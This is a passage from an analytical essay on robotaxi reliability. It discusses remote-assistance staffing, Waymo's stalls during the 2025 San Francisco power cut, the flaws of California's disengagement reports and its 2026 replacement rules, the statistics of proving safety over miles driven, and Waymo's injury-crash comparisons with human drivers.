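The middle row is close to what Cruise reported. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to the post on Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. At that ratio a company saves only two thirds of the labour.

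Most of the labour savings come early. Going from five cars per helper to 50 requires a tenfold cut in requests for help, or one nine, and saves another 18% of the original labour. The next nine, at 500 cars per helper, would save less than 2% more. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that his cars already needed so little help that reducing it much further would not save a lot of money. A company can therefore stop reducing its rate of help requests much sooner than it can stop reducing its crash rate.

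The last column matters little as long as cars need help independently of one another. In a fleet of 1,000 cars with 50 helpers, if each car needs help 2.5% of the time, about 25 cars will need help at any moment. By chance alone, that number would almost never exceed 50. This calculation doesn't apply when a single event confuses hundreds of cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But it sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution that dated from when the fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests created a backlog.

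The requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes later. Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of them due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

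*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, perhaps because many cars still had to cross dark junctions to get off the streets. Some stalled cars blocked each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

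Waymo probably wasn't short of staff by its normal standards. If it had about 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, that was one for every 12 cars that drove in the area, although the agents also covered other cities. The problem was that a car could get past one dark junction and need another answer at the next. Fortune (2025) reported that Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management. Waymo had also had a warning the previous June, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response.

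Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is a better fix than hiring more agents because it removes the need for those requests. But it only works if Waymo can reach the cars. San Francisco wants regulators to make companies plan for earthquakes and communications failures too. If the mobile network failed, hundreds of cars might have to find somewhere to pull over at the same time, without remote help.

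## Disengagement reports and what they can show

Robotaxi companies won't publish how often their driverless cars need remote help, but for more than ten years California made them publish a similar figure, disengagements, for cars in testing. A disengagement happens when the software hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Companies also reported their test mileage, and miles per disengagement is a rough measure of reliability. No other public record covers one company's driving software for so long, so these reports are the obvious place to check Karpathy's claim about nines. But miles per disengagement is a poor measure, and California abolished the reports in April 2026.

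### What companies had to report

California's disengagement reporting rule dates from 2014 and applied to every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to count a disengagement when the car detected a failure of its technology or when the test driver had to "take immediate manual control" for safety. A similar rule covered cars with nobody inside. Each annual report covered December through November. It listed every car's monthly mileage and, for each disengagement, the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software or a person had started it.

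The rule didn't cover driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation or with any system below level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Tesla's FSD is level 2, so the reports leave out the billions of miles customers have driven with it, and nobody can use them to check Karpathy's memory of two or three nines at Tesla.

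Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge for driverless rides. This exemption left out most of Waymo's driving. Its cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its supervised test cars drove about 3 to 4 million miles a year.

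### Waymo's figures from 2015 to 2025

The table shows the supervised test miles and disengagements from the filings of Google and later Waymo, with the results rounded. The first report covers 14 months, starting in September 2014.

| Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 |
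| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 2.9 million | about 170 | 17,100 |
| 2023 | 3.7 million | about 210 | 17,300 |
| 2024 | – | – | less than in 2025 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,200 |

The 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which also reports that Waymo did better than in 2024.

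The record of 29,900 miles per disengagement in 2020 is the least reliable figure of the later years. It depends on only 21 disengagements, and if these happen at random, a true average anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles could easily have produced it. Lockdowns also kept many test cars off the road that year, as Hawkins wrote in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*, and emptier streets probably made the remaining miles easier.

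Waymo had 292 disengagements in 2021, too many for chance to explain the fall to 8,000 miles per disengagement. The most likely cause is that Waymo was moving its tests into the crowded streets of San Francisco, in a new type of car. Judged by this figure, Waymo was less ready to remove the driver than in 2018. Yet it did so in San Francisco in March 2022, four months after the reporting year ended.

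### How many years each nine took

The number of nines gained between two years is

log₁₀(miles per disengagement at the end ÷ miles per disengagement at the start)

For 2016 to 2020, this gives log₁₀(29,900 ÷ 5,100), or about three quarters of a nine. Other start and end years give very different answers.

| Period | Change in miles per disengagement | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
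| 2015 to 2016 | 4.1 times | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2015 to 2020 | 24 times | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 2016 to 2020 | 5.8 times | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2015 to 2025 | 15 times | 1.2 | 8 |
| 2017 to 2022 | 3 times | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2016 to 2025 | 3.8 times | 0.6 | 16 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 0.64 times | −0.2 | None gained |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all ten known figures gives one nine about every 11 years, far slower than the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy remembers from Tesla. In the row for 2017 to 2022, which covers his years there, Waymo gained half a nine.

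However, Google's first report already shows more than three nines per mile, while Tesla started from a much lower level. The reports therefore can't show how long the first nines took, and progress may have been fastest during that period.

Waymo made about half of its total gain over the ten years in the first year. The company also grew a great deal over the decade, so by this measure the later gains took more work as well as more time. But a disengagement in 2025 almost certainly doesn't mean the same thing as one in 2015, so this comparison can't be used as evidence against Karpathy's claim that each nine takes equal work, or for the view that each nine is harder than the last.

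### Why the figure misleads

Companies decided for themselves which events to report. Google explained in its first report that its test drivers switched the software off many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Its engineers replayed takeovers in simulation to judge whether they had mattered for safety. Google reported 69 that had, along with 272 failures that the software had detected itself. This is a sensible way to find serious mistakes, but it makes a company's published count depend on its own simulator.

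Apple's reports show how much the choice of which disengagements to count can matter. *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (Matthews, 2019) reports that Apple had the most disengagements per mile of any company in 2018. It averaged about one per mile because for much of the period it counted nearly every takeover. From July it counted only those it considered important, and its average rose to roughly 2,000 miles per disengagement, a gain of more than three nines that came mostly from the change in counting.

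Chen and Shladover (2024) argue in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that the rule was worded too imprecisely to produce uniform reports. Even the DMV has described it inconsistently. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new regulations, the department writes that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule required them to report only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

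Test miles also get harder as the software improves, because a company moves its supervised cars to places where they still need supervision. Suppose a company's cars go 50,000 miles between disengagements on easy streets and 5,000 on hard ones, and drive equal distances on each. The company will report about 9,100 miles per disengagement. It then halves the failure rate everywhere and opens the easy streets to driverless rides under a deployment permit. The supervised cars now drive only on hard streets, so the company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement. The reported figure has risen by only 10%, although the software is twice as reliable.

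Something like this probably happened to Waymo. By 2025 its driverless service covered most of San Francisco, and it was testing supervised cars in new places such as San Diego. On any fixed set of streets, its software has therefore almost certainly improved faster than one nine every 11 years, but the reports don't contain enough detail to calculate how much faster.

Nuro may have had the same problem. Its cars went about 2,000 miles between disengagements in both 2019 and 2024, then 646 in 2025. That year, after years of work on delivery vehicles, it was preparing to supply robotaxis to Uber. Consumer Watchdog treats the fall as evidence that Nuro's technology isn't ready, but it could also mean that Nuro had begun testing its cars on a harder job. The DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies, but newspapers and campaigners used them that way every year.

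The safety driver's habits also affect the count. In a million miles, the software might make ten mistakes that would cause a crash and another 90 that it would correct by itself a moment later. A driver who waits until the last second takes over ten times. A cautious driver can't know which mistakes the software will correct, and so takes over 100 times. If the company reports every takeover, the software looks one nine worse with the cautious driver, even though that driver is doing the job properly.

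This gives a company that cares about its ranking a reason to discourage caution. The company could also drive extra miles on easy roads or move its hardest tests to another state, where California's rule doesn't apply. The filings can't show whether any company has done these things.

Finally, a trivial takeover and a narrow escape each count as one disengagement. Chen and Shladover cite an analysis by Song and colleagues, which concluded that 68% of disengagements happened when a crash was otherwise imminent. Google's simulations for its first report suggested that 13 of the 69 takeovers by drivers prevented contact, a much smaller share.

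A single fault can be serious. In October 2021, a rounding error caused the software in one of Pony.ai's driverless cars to shut down, and the car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds. An alert safety driver might have steered away, and the fault would then have been recorded as another disengagement in an annual report.

### Cruise's good figures

In 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,000 supervised miles, or one every 96,000 miles. Its cars went more than five times as far between disengagements as Waymo's, which made Cruise look like the leader.

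Cruise and Waymo ranked in the opposite order in crash data for their driverless cars. Chen and Shladover compared these cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, using driverless miles from March 2022 to August 2023. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Waymo's crashed less often, but the cars had driven too few miles to show whether either company's were safer than human drivers.

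According to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023 after its cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise lost its driverless permits that October and never got them back.

Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars requested remote help every four to five miles, about 20,000 times as often as its safety drivers had reported taking over. That is a difference of more than four nines. The figure of 96,000 miles may still have been accurate, because a request for help doesn't count as a disengagement under California's definition. Most of the requests were probably minor, but a company planning to run thousands of driverless cars needs to know how often they request help as well as how often they disengage, and California collected only the disengagements.

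### What replaced the reports in 2026

The DMV at first planned to collect more disengagement data, proposing in April 2025 to make the reports monthly, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load*. That December, it revised the proposal to remove the reports, as Transport Topics reported in *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The DMV said the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It had also heard from stakeholders that reporting routine takeovers was a burden.

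California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, and they took effect the same day. Companies had to begin monthly reports on 26 August and send the first quarterly reports by 30 September (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Police could issue notices for traffic violations from 1 July.

| What companies report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
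| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| System failures in which a person in the car takes over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly |
| Immobilised cars | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

Companies must also report crashes under all three permits.

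Hard braking is much easier to define than a disengagement. The rule counts braking as hard when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The car's records can show whether that happened, so nobody has to guess what a driver was thinking. But the rule covers only roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, and most streets in San Francisco have a limit of 25 or less. It also gives companies a reason to make their cars brake less, which is good only if the braking was unnecessary.

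Companies will still have some discretion over what counts as a system failure. A takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably. If the software works as designed but makes a bad decision, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. But the DMV's January 2026 draft requires companies to report every such failure regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened next, so they can't use a simulator to filter the list as Google did.

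A car counts as immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. This definition should capture many of the failures that troubled San Francisco, and it finally covers cars in paid service. But it leaves out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco power cut, only the 60 or so that ended with people retrieving the car would count.

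The new measures would also leave out most of Waymo's freeway failures. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane hasn't braked hard or become stuck, and a driverless car has nobody in the seat to take over. Unless there is a crash, the mistake appears in these reports only if a police officer sees it and writes a notice.

Companies must now report both miles and immobilised cars for their paid driverless services, which is the more useful change for counting nines. Dividing the number of immobilised cars by miles will give California its first regular failure rate for cars with nobody at the wheel. This rate can't extend Waymo's old series because the events and the roads are different, so we will need several years of reports to see how fast it is falling.

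## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

California's new reports count cars that get stuck, which happens often enough to measure within months in a large fleet. Deaths are so rare that a small fleet could drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles it would take to tell whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. At the time, Google had 55 self-driving cars and about 1.3 million miles of test driving.

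### Miles without a death

If deaths happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the earlier formula for a clean run gives the chance of driving *m* miles without one:

exp(−*rm*)

In 2013, the year Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly that deadly would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance proves little. To be 95% sure that a fleet is safer than this, we need a distance that an equally deadly fleet would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

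exp(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

If *r* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, *m* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Each death raises the distance needed for the same confidence.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
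| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

The company also has to choose the distance in advance. If it checks its record every month and announces the first favourable result, it will be fooled by luck more than 5% of the time.

### Billions of miles for a precise answer

Measuring a self-driving car's death rate takes more miles than showing that it is lower than the human rate. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so an estimate based on few deaths is very uncertain. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, we need (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

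A small improvement is just as hard to prove. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths, and a car 20% safer would be involved in about 43. Random variation can easily obscure a gap of 11. Kalra and Paddock found that a test of this length would detect the improvement only half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles. To detect a 5% improvement just as reliably, it would have to drive 215 billion.

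A much safer car can be shown to be safe in fewer miles. If its death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of completing 578 million miles with two deaths or fewer, which would pass the test in the table above.

### Why injuries settle sooner

A company needs proportionally fewer miles to draw a conclusion about a more common outcome. Americans reported about 70 injuries for every death, so the same conclusion about injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles.

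| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with none, to beat that rate | Miles to measure the rate within 20% | Miles to prove a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety, according to Automotive Fleet. That is true for deaths and for small improvements. But if a car has 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, about 8 million miles is usually enough to show that it is better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), the first large comparison by Waymo's researchers, covers 7.1 million driverless miles. At the national rates above, human drivers would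 have had five or six injuries and fewer than 0.1 deaths over that distance.

A good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths, because software could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills people. The usual ratio of 70 injuries to one death would then not apply.

### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In May, newspapers were still citing its total through December 2025, which was 170 million. At the pace it kept between December and June, Waymo would have passed 275 million in early July.

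But Waymo has not had a perfect record. At least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by June:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped in a queue of traffic. An SUV travelling at extreme speed hit the car behind it, which then hit the Waymo. One person in another vehicle died, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Waymo's filing with NHTSA says that the rider fell into the road. He landed in the path of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

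A third death occurred in August, after the period covered by the mileage total. A car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

None of these accounts suggests that Waymo's software caused the death. But Waymo's two deaths come from counting every fatal crash that involved one of its cars, whoever caused it, so we should compare them with how often an average vehicle is in a fatal crash, regardless of fault. RAND's rate doesn't measure this, because it counts each death once even if the crash involved three vehicles. In 2024, vehicles were in a fatal crash once every 59 million miles on average, so we would expect 4.6 such crashes over Waymo's distance. An average fleet would have two or fewer about one time in six, so Waymo's record is encouraging but could be luck.

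If we instead counted only the deaths that a driver caused, Waymo's total would probably be zero. If every human death had exactly one driver at fault, RAND's rate would be the right comparison, and an average fleet would have a 5.2% chance of matching Waymo's record, just above the 5% that the 95% standard allows. But some deaths are not any driver's fault, which lowers the human rate and increases the miles needed.

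It can also be hard to tell which crashes a self-driving car caused. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 in San Francisco because it wasn't approved for freeways and had ended up on one by mistake. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo would exclude this crash from its comparison with human drivers, even if somebody had died, because nothing touched the Waymo and police data also omit vehicles that nobody hit.

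Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so the title of Zipper's *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) still holds for deaths. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found far fewer crashes in its independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

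### What each further nine adds

The distance needed is about 3 ÷ *r*, so each additional nine requires ten times as many miles. The table compares RAND's hundred test cars with Waymo's fleet, which drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

| Failure rate to rule out | Miles without a failure | Time for 100 test cars | Time for Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million miles | 3 million | 7 weeks | 5 days |
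| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 16 months | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 14 years | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 137 years | 15 years |

Even if Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of engineering work, a company needs a fleet ten times larger to prove each additional nine in the same amount of time. Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars would make its fleet about five times larger, which would cut the time in the last row to about three years.

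Smaller fleets provide much less evidence of safety. If Tesla's robotaxis had driven all of their 10 million miles without an employee and without a death, that record would rule out only a death rate more than 27 times that of human drivers.

### Whether old miles still count

These calculations assume that the software stays the same, but companies keep changing it. If Waymo released a new version every six weeks and restarted the count each time, it would drive about 23 million miles per version at its early 2026 pace. That is plenty to check for a high injury rate. But even if there were no deaths, Waymo could conclude only that the version was less than 12 times as deadly as human drivers.

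Waymo therefore combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that separating them would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up more of the total because the fleet has grown. More than a third of the total came from the first half of 2026. The versions also share a lot, including some faults. NHTSA lists both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems in the May 2026 flood recall, so the newer one inherited or repeated that weakness.

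Miles driven on earlier software can't reveal a fault that a new version introduces, though. Waymo already had more than 100 million driverless miles when its August 2025 software release caused cars to drive past stopped school buses. Those miles were good evidence that its engineers usually released safe software, but they could not show that this release was safe.

The same problem arises when a company changes where its cars drive. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow, so it provides little evidence about freeways or winters in Denver.

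### What companies use before they have the miles

A company can't collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles before it removes the first driver. Supervised miles aren't a substitute, because they measure the safety driver as well as the software. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence.

Simulation is the cheapest way to add miles. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, more than even RAND's 11 billion, but simulated miles count as real miles in the formula only if the simulated traffic is as dangerous and varied as real traffic.

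Developers can also test their software in simulations of real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the software could avoid starting many of these crashes just by not being drunk or speeding.

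These tests include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal mistakes that people wouldn't make. Suppose a car avoided 90% of the deaths human drivers are involved in, but every 100 million miles it caused one death that a human driver wouldn't have. Its death rate would be 0.11 + 1, or 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly worse than the human rate of 1.09.

Waymo's model of an attentive driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo also uses it in deciding when to remove the safety driver. NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But the comparison depends on the model's reaction times being realistic, and it mostly measures what happens once the danger has appeared.

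In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, faster than a human could have. Understanding AI questions whether the car should have been more cautious, since it was school drop-off time and a 15 mph zone began only 40 feet away. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, and a comparison of braking alone doesn't account for that.

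Companies bring this evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to release. Waymo starts with the claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk, then divides possible hazards into groups covering the vehicle, its driving and the operation of the service. For each group, it sets acceptance criteria, the results a new version must achieve before release. For example, engineers might require the car to give way to a fire engine in a certain share of simulated encounters.

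A safety case can cover dangers too rare to appear in crash statistics, but it works only if the company has listed the important hazards, set strict enough criteria and used tests that predict what happens on the road. Waymo writes its own criteria, though it says the process also includes independent analysis. It says every new version goes through this process, so the software in the cars that drove into freeway construction zones presumably passed it.

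Delaying release until a car is proven safe can also cause harm. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which modelled the release of cars only slightly safer than human drivers and found that this would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it holds only if the first cars are already safer than people, and a company can't yet know that from its driving record when it removes the driver.

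## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a fair test of how often they injure people. It is harder to make sure that a "crash" means the same thing for the cars and for human drivers. In 2018 Banerjee and colleagues compared 42 crashes from California's filings with national figures and concluded that self-driving cars' crash rate per mile was 15 to 4,000 times that of human drivers, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). But California made companies report crashes with any amount of damage, while human drivers usually have to report a crash only if it injures somebody or does more than about $1,000 of damage. That difference probably accounts for much of the gap. Other early studies covered fewer than 20 crashes and reached conflicting conclusions about whether the cars or human drivers were safer.

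### How the comparison is built

A crash-rate comparison needs four numbers: crashes and miles for the cars, and crashes and miles for people.

Data on driverless car crashes come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone can't support a comparison with human drivers. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by area, but other companies publish little or no mileage data, so almost every study of driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

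The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the company operates. They leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

They then adjust for where in each county the cars drive. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the quiet parts of a city and 10 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the quiet parts. Their average is 3.6. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 8.4. With 5 injury crashes per million miles, it would look worse than the average driver even though it was much safer than people on the same streets.

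The last big adjustment is for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers divide the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Over 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. With that many crashes, chance could shift the reduction by only about three percentage points either way.

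| Area | Miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars compare best with human drivers in San Francisco, mainly because the benchmark there is high.

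Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill somebody, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, because a fleet that averaged between 0.6 and 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three.

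Two of the three are probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe, in which someone else hit the Waymo or the car behind it. So serious crashes that the software caused must be very rare.

The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only after obtaining the police report, and marks it "unknown" until then. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%. In June, Waymo (2026) published figures to the end of March that also imply three serious crashes. That would mean Waymo had no more over the next 50 million miles, a distance in which human drivers would have had about eight, but the newest crashes are the most likely to be waiting for a police report.

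### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. The last column of the table comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's | Reduction | Reduction at 56.7 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
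| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | – |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 92% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 93% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 74% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 82% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | – |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

Intersections account for almost half of Waymo's total reduction in crashes compared with human drivers. People cause many intersection crashes by running red lights or misjudging a gap in traffic, and many single-vehicle crashes by speeding, driving drunk or falling asleep.

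The 48% reduction in rear-end crashes is close to the most that careful driving alone could achieve, though it's smaller than the other reductions. In every two-car rear-end crash, one car hits the other, so an average driver hits another car about as often as they get hit. A car that never hit anyone from behind, but got hit as often as everybody else, would have 50% fewer rear-end crashes.

Other data support this explanation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and reports only one case of a Waymo hitting the vehicle ahead, which occurred in a simulation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024. In those crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind.

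That ratio could mislead if driverless cars brake so abruptly that they cause other drivers to hit them from behind. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars hit from behind were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. This is somewhat reassuring, though a car can brake too hard without stopping.

Jang's study compared the share of crashes belonging to each type, so it didn't need mileage. It used a language model to sort the companies' written crash descriptions into the categories that NHTSA uses for human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was less than half the share for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. But these shares can't show whether the cars turn left more safely or just less often.

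### Why the reduction has stayed near 80%

In 2023, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far, in more cities, and the reduction is now 82%. That makes injury crashes 5.6 times rarer than for human drivers, or about three quarters of a nine. Another nine would require a further tenfold drop, to 98% fewer crashes than human drivers, or about 18 crashes instead of 183.

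Waymo's explanation is that the driving got harder. In its June update, the company argued that performance held steady while it connected its Bay Area service areas, began serving airports and expanded to Atlanta. That is an achievement, since a fleet's safety record could easily worsen as it expands. But the benchmark already accounts for much of the added difficulty. If a new area is twice as dangerous for everybody, the human crash rate doubles too, and better software would still produce a larger percentage reduction. Harder driving conditions can hide an improvement only if they are harder for the software than for people.

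The record in Waymo's two oldest markets, Phoenix and San Francisco, doesn't show much improvement either. By the end of 2024 its cars had driven 44 million miles there and been in 13 crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 78, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.30 such crashes per million miles, and by June 2026 it was about 0.31 in the same two markets. Both service areas had grown in the meantime, and 13 crashes is a small number, but a tenfold drop in the rate, or one more nine, would have been obvious.

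Rear-end crashes and crashes that follow an earlier one make up 111 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and in most of these somebody else probably hit the Waymo. Even if Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, its total reduction compared with human drivers would rise only from 82% to 89%. The total is therefore a poor measure of how fast the software is improving, though it is a good measure of how dangerous it is to have these cars on the road.

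The rest of the crash-type table shows possible progress. Waymo's rate of side-to-side injury crashes fell from 26% to 18% of the human rate, and its rate of crashes with cyclists fell from 18% to 14%. These figures are based on 12 side-to-side crashes and 9 cyclist crashes, so the changes could be due to chance.

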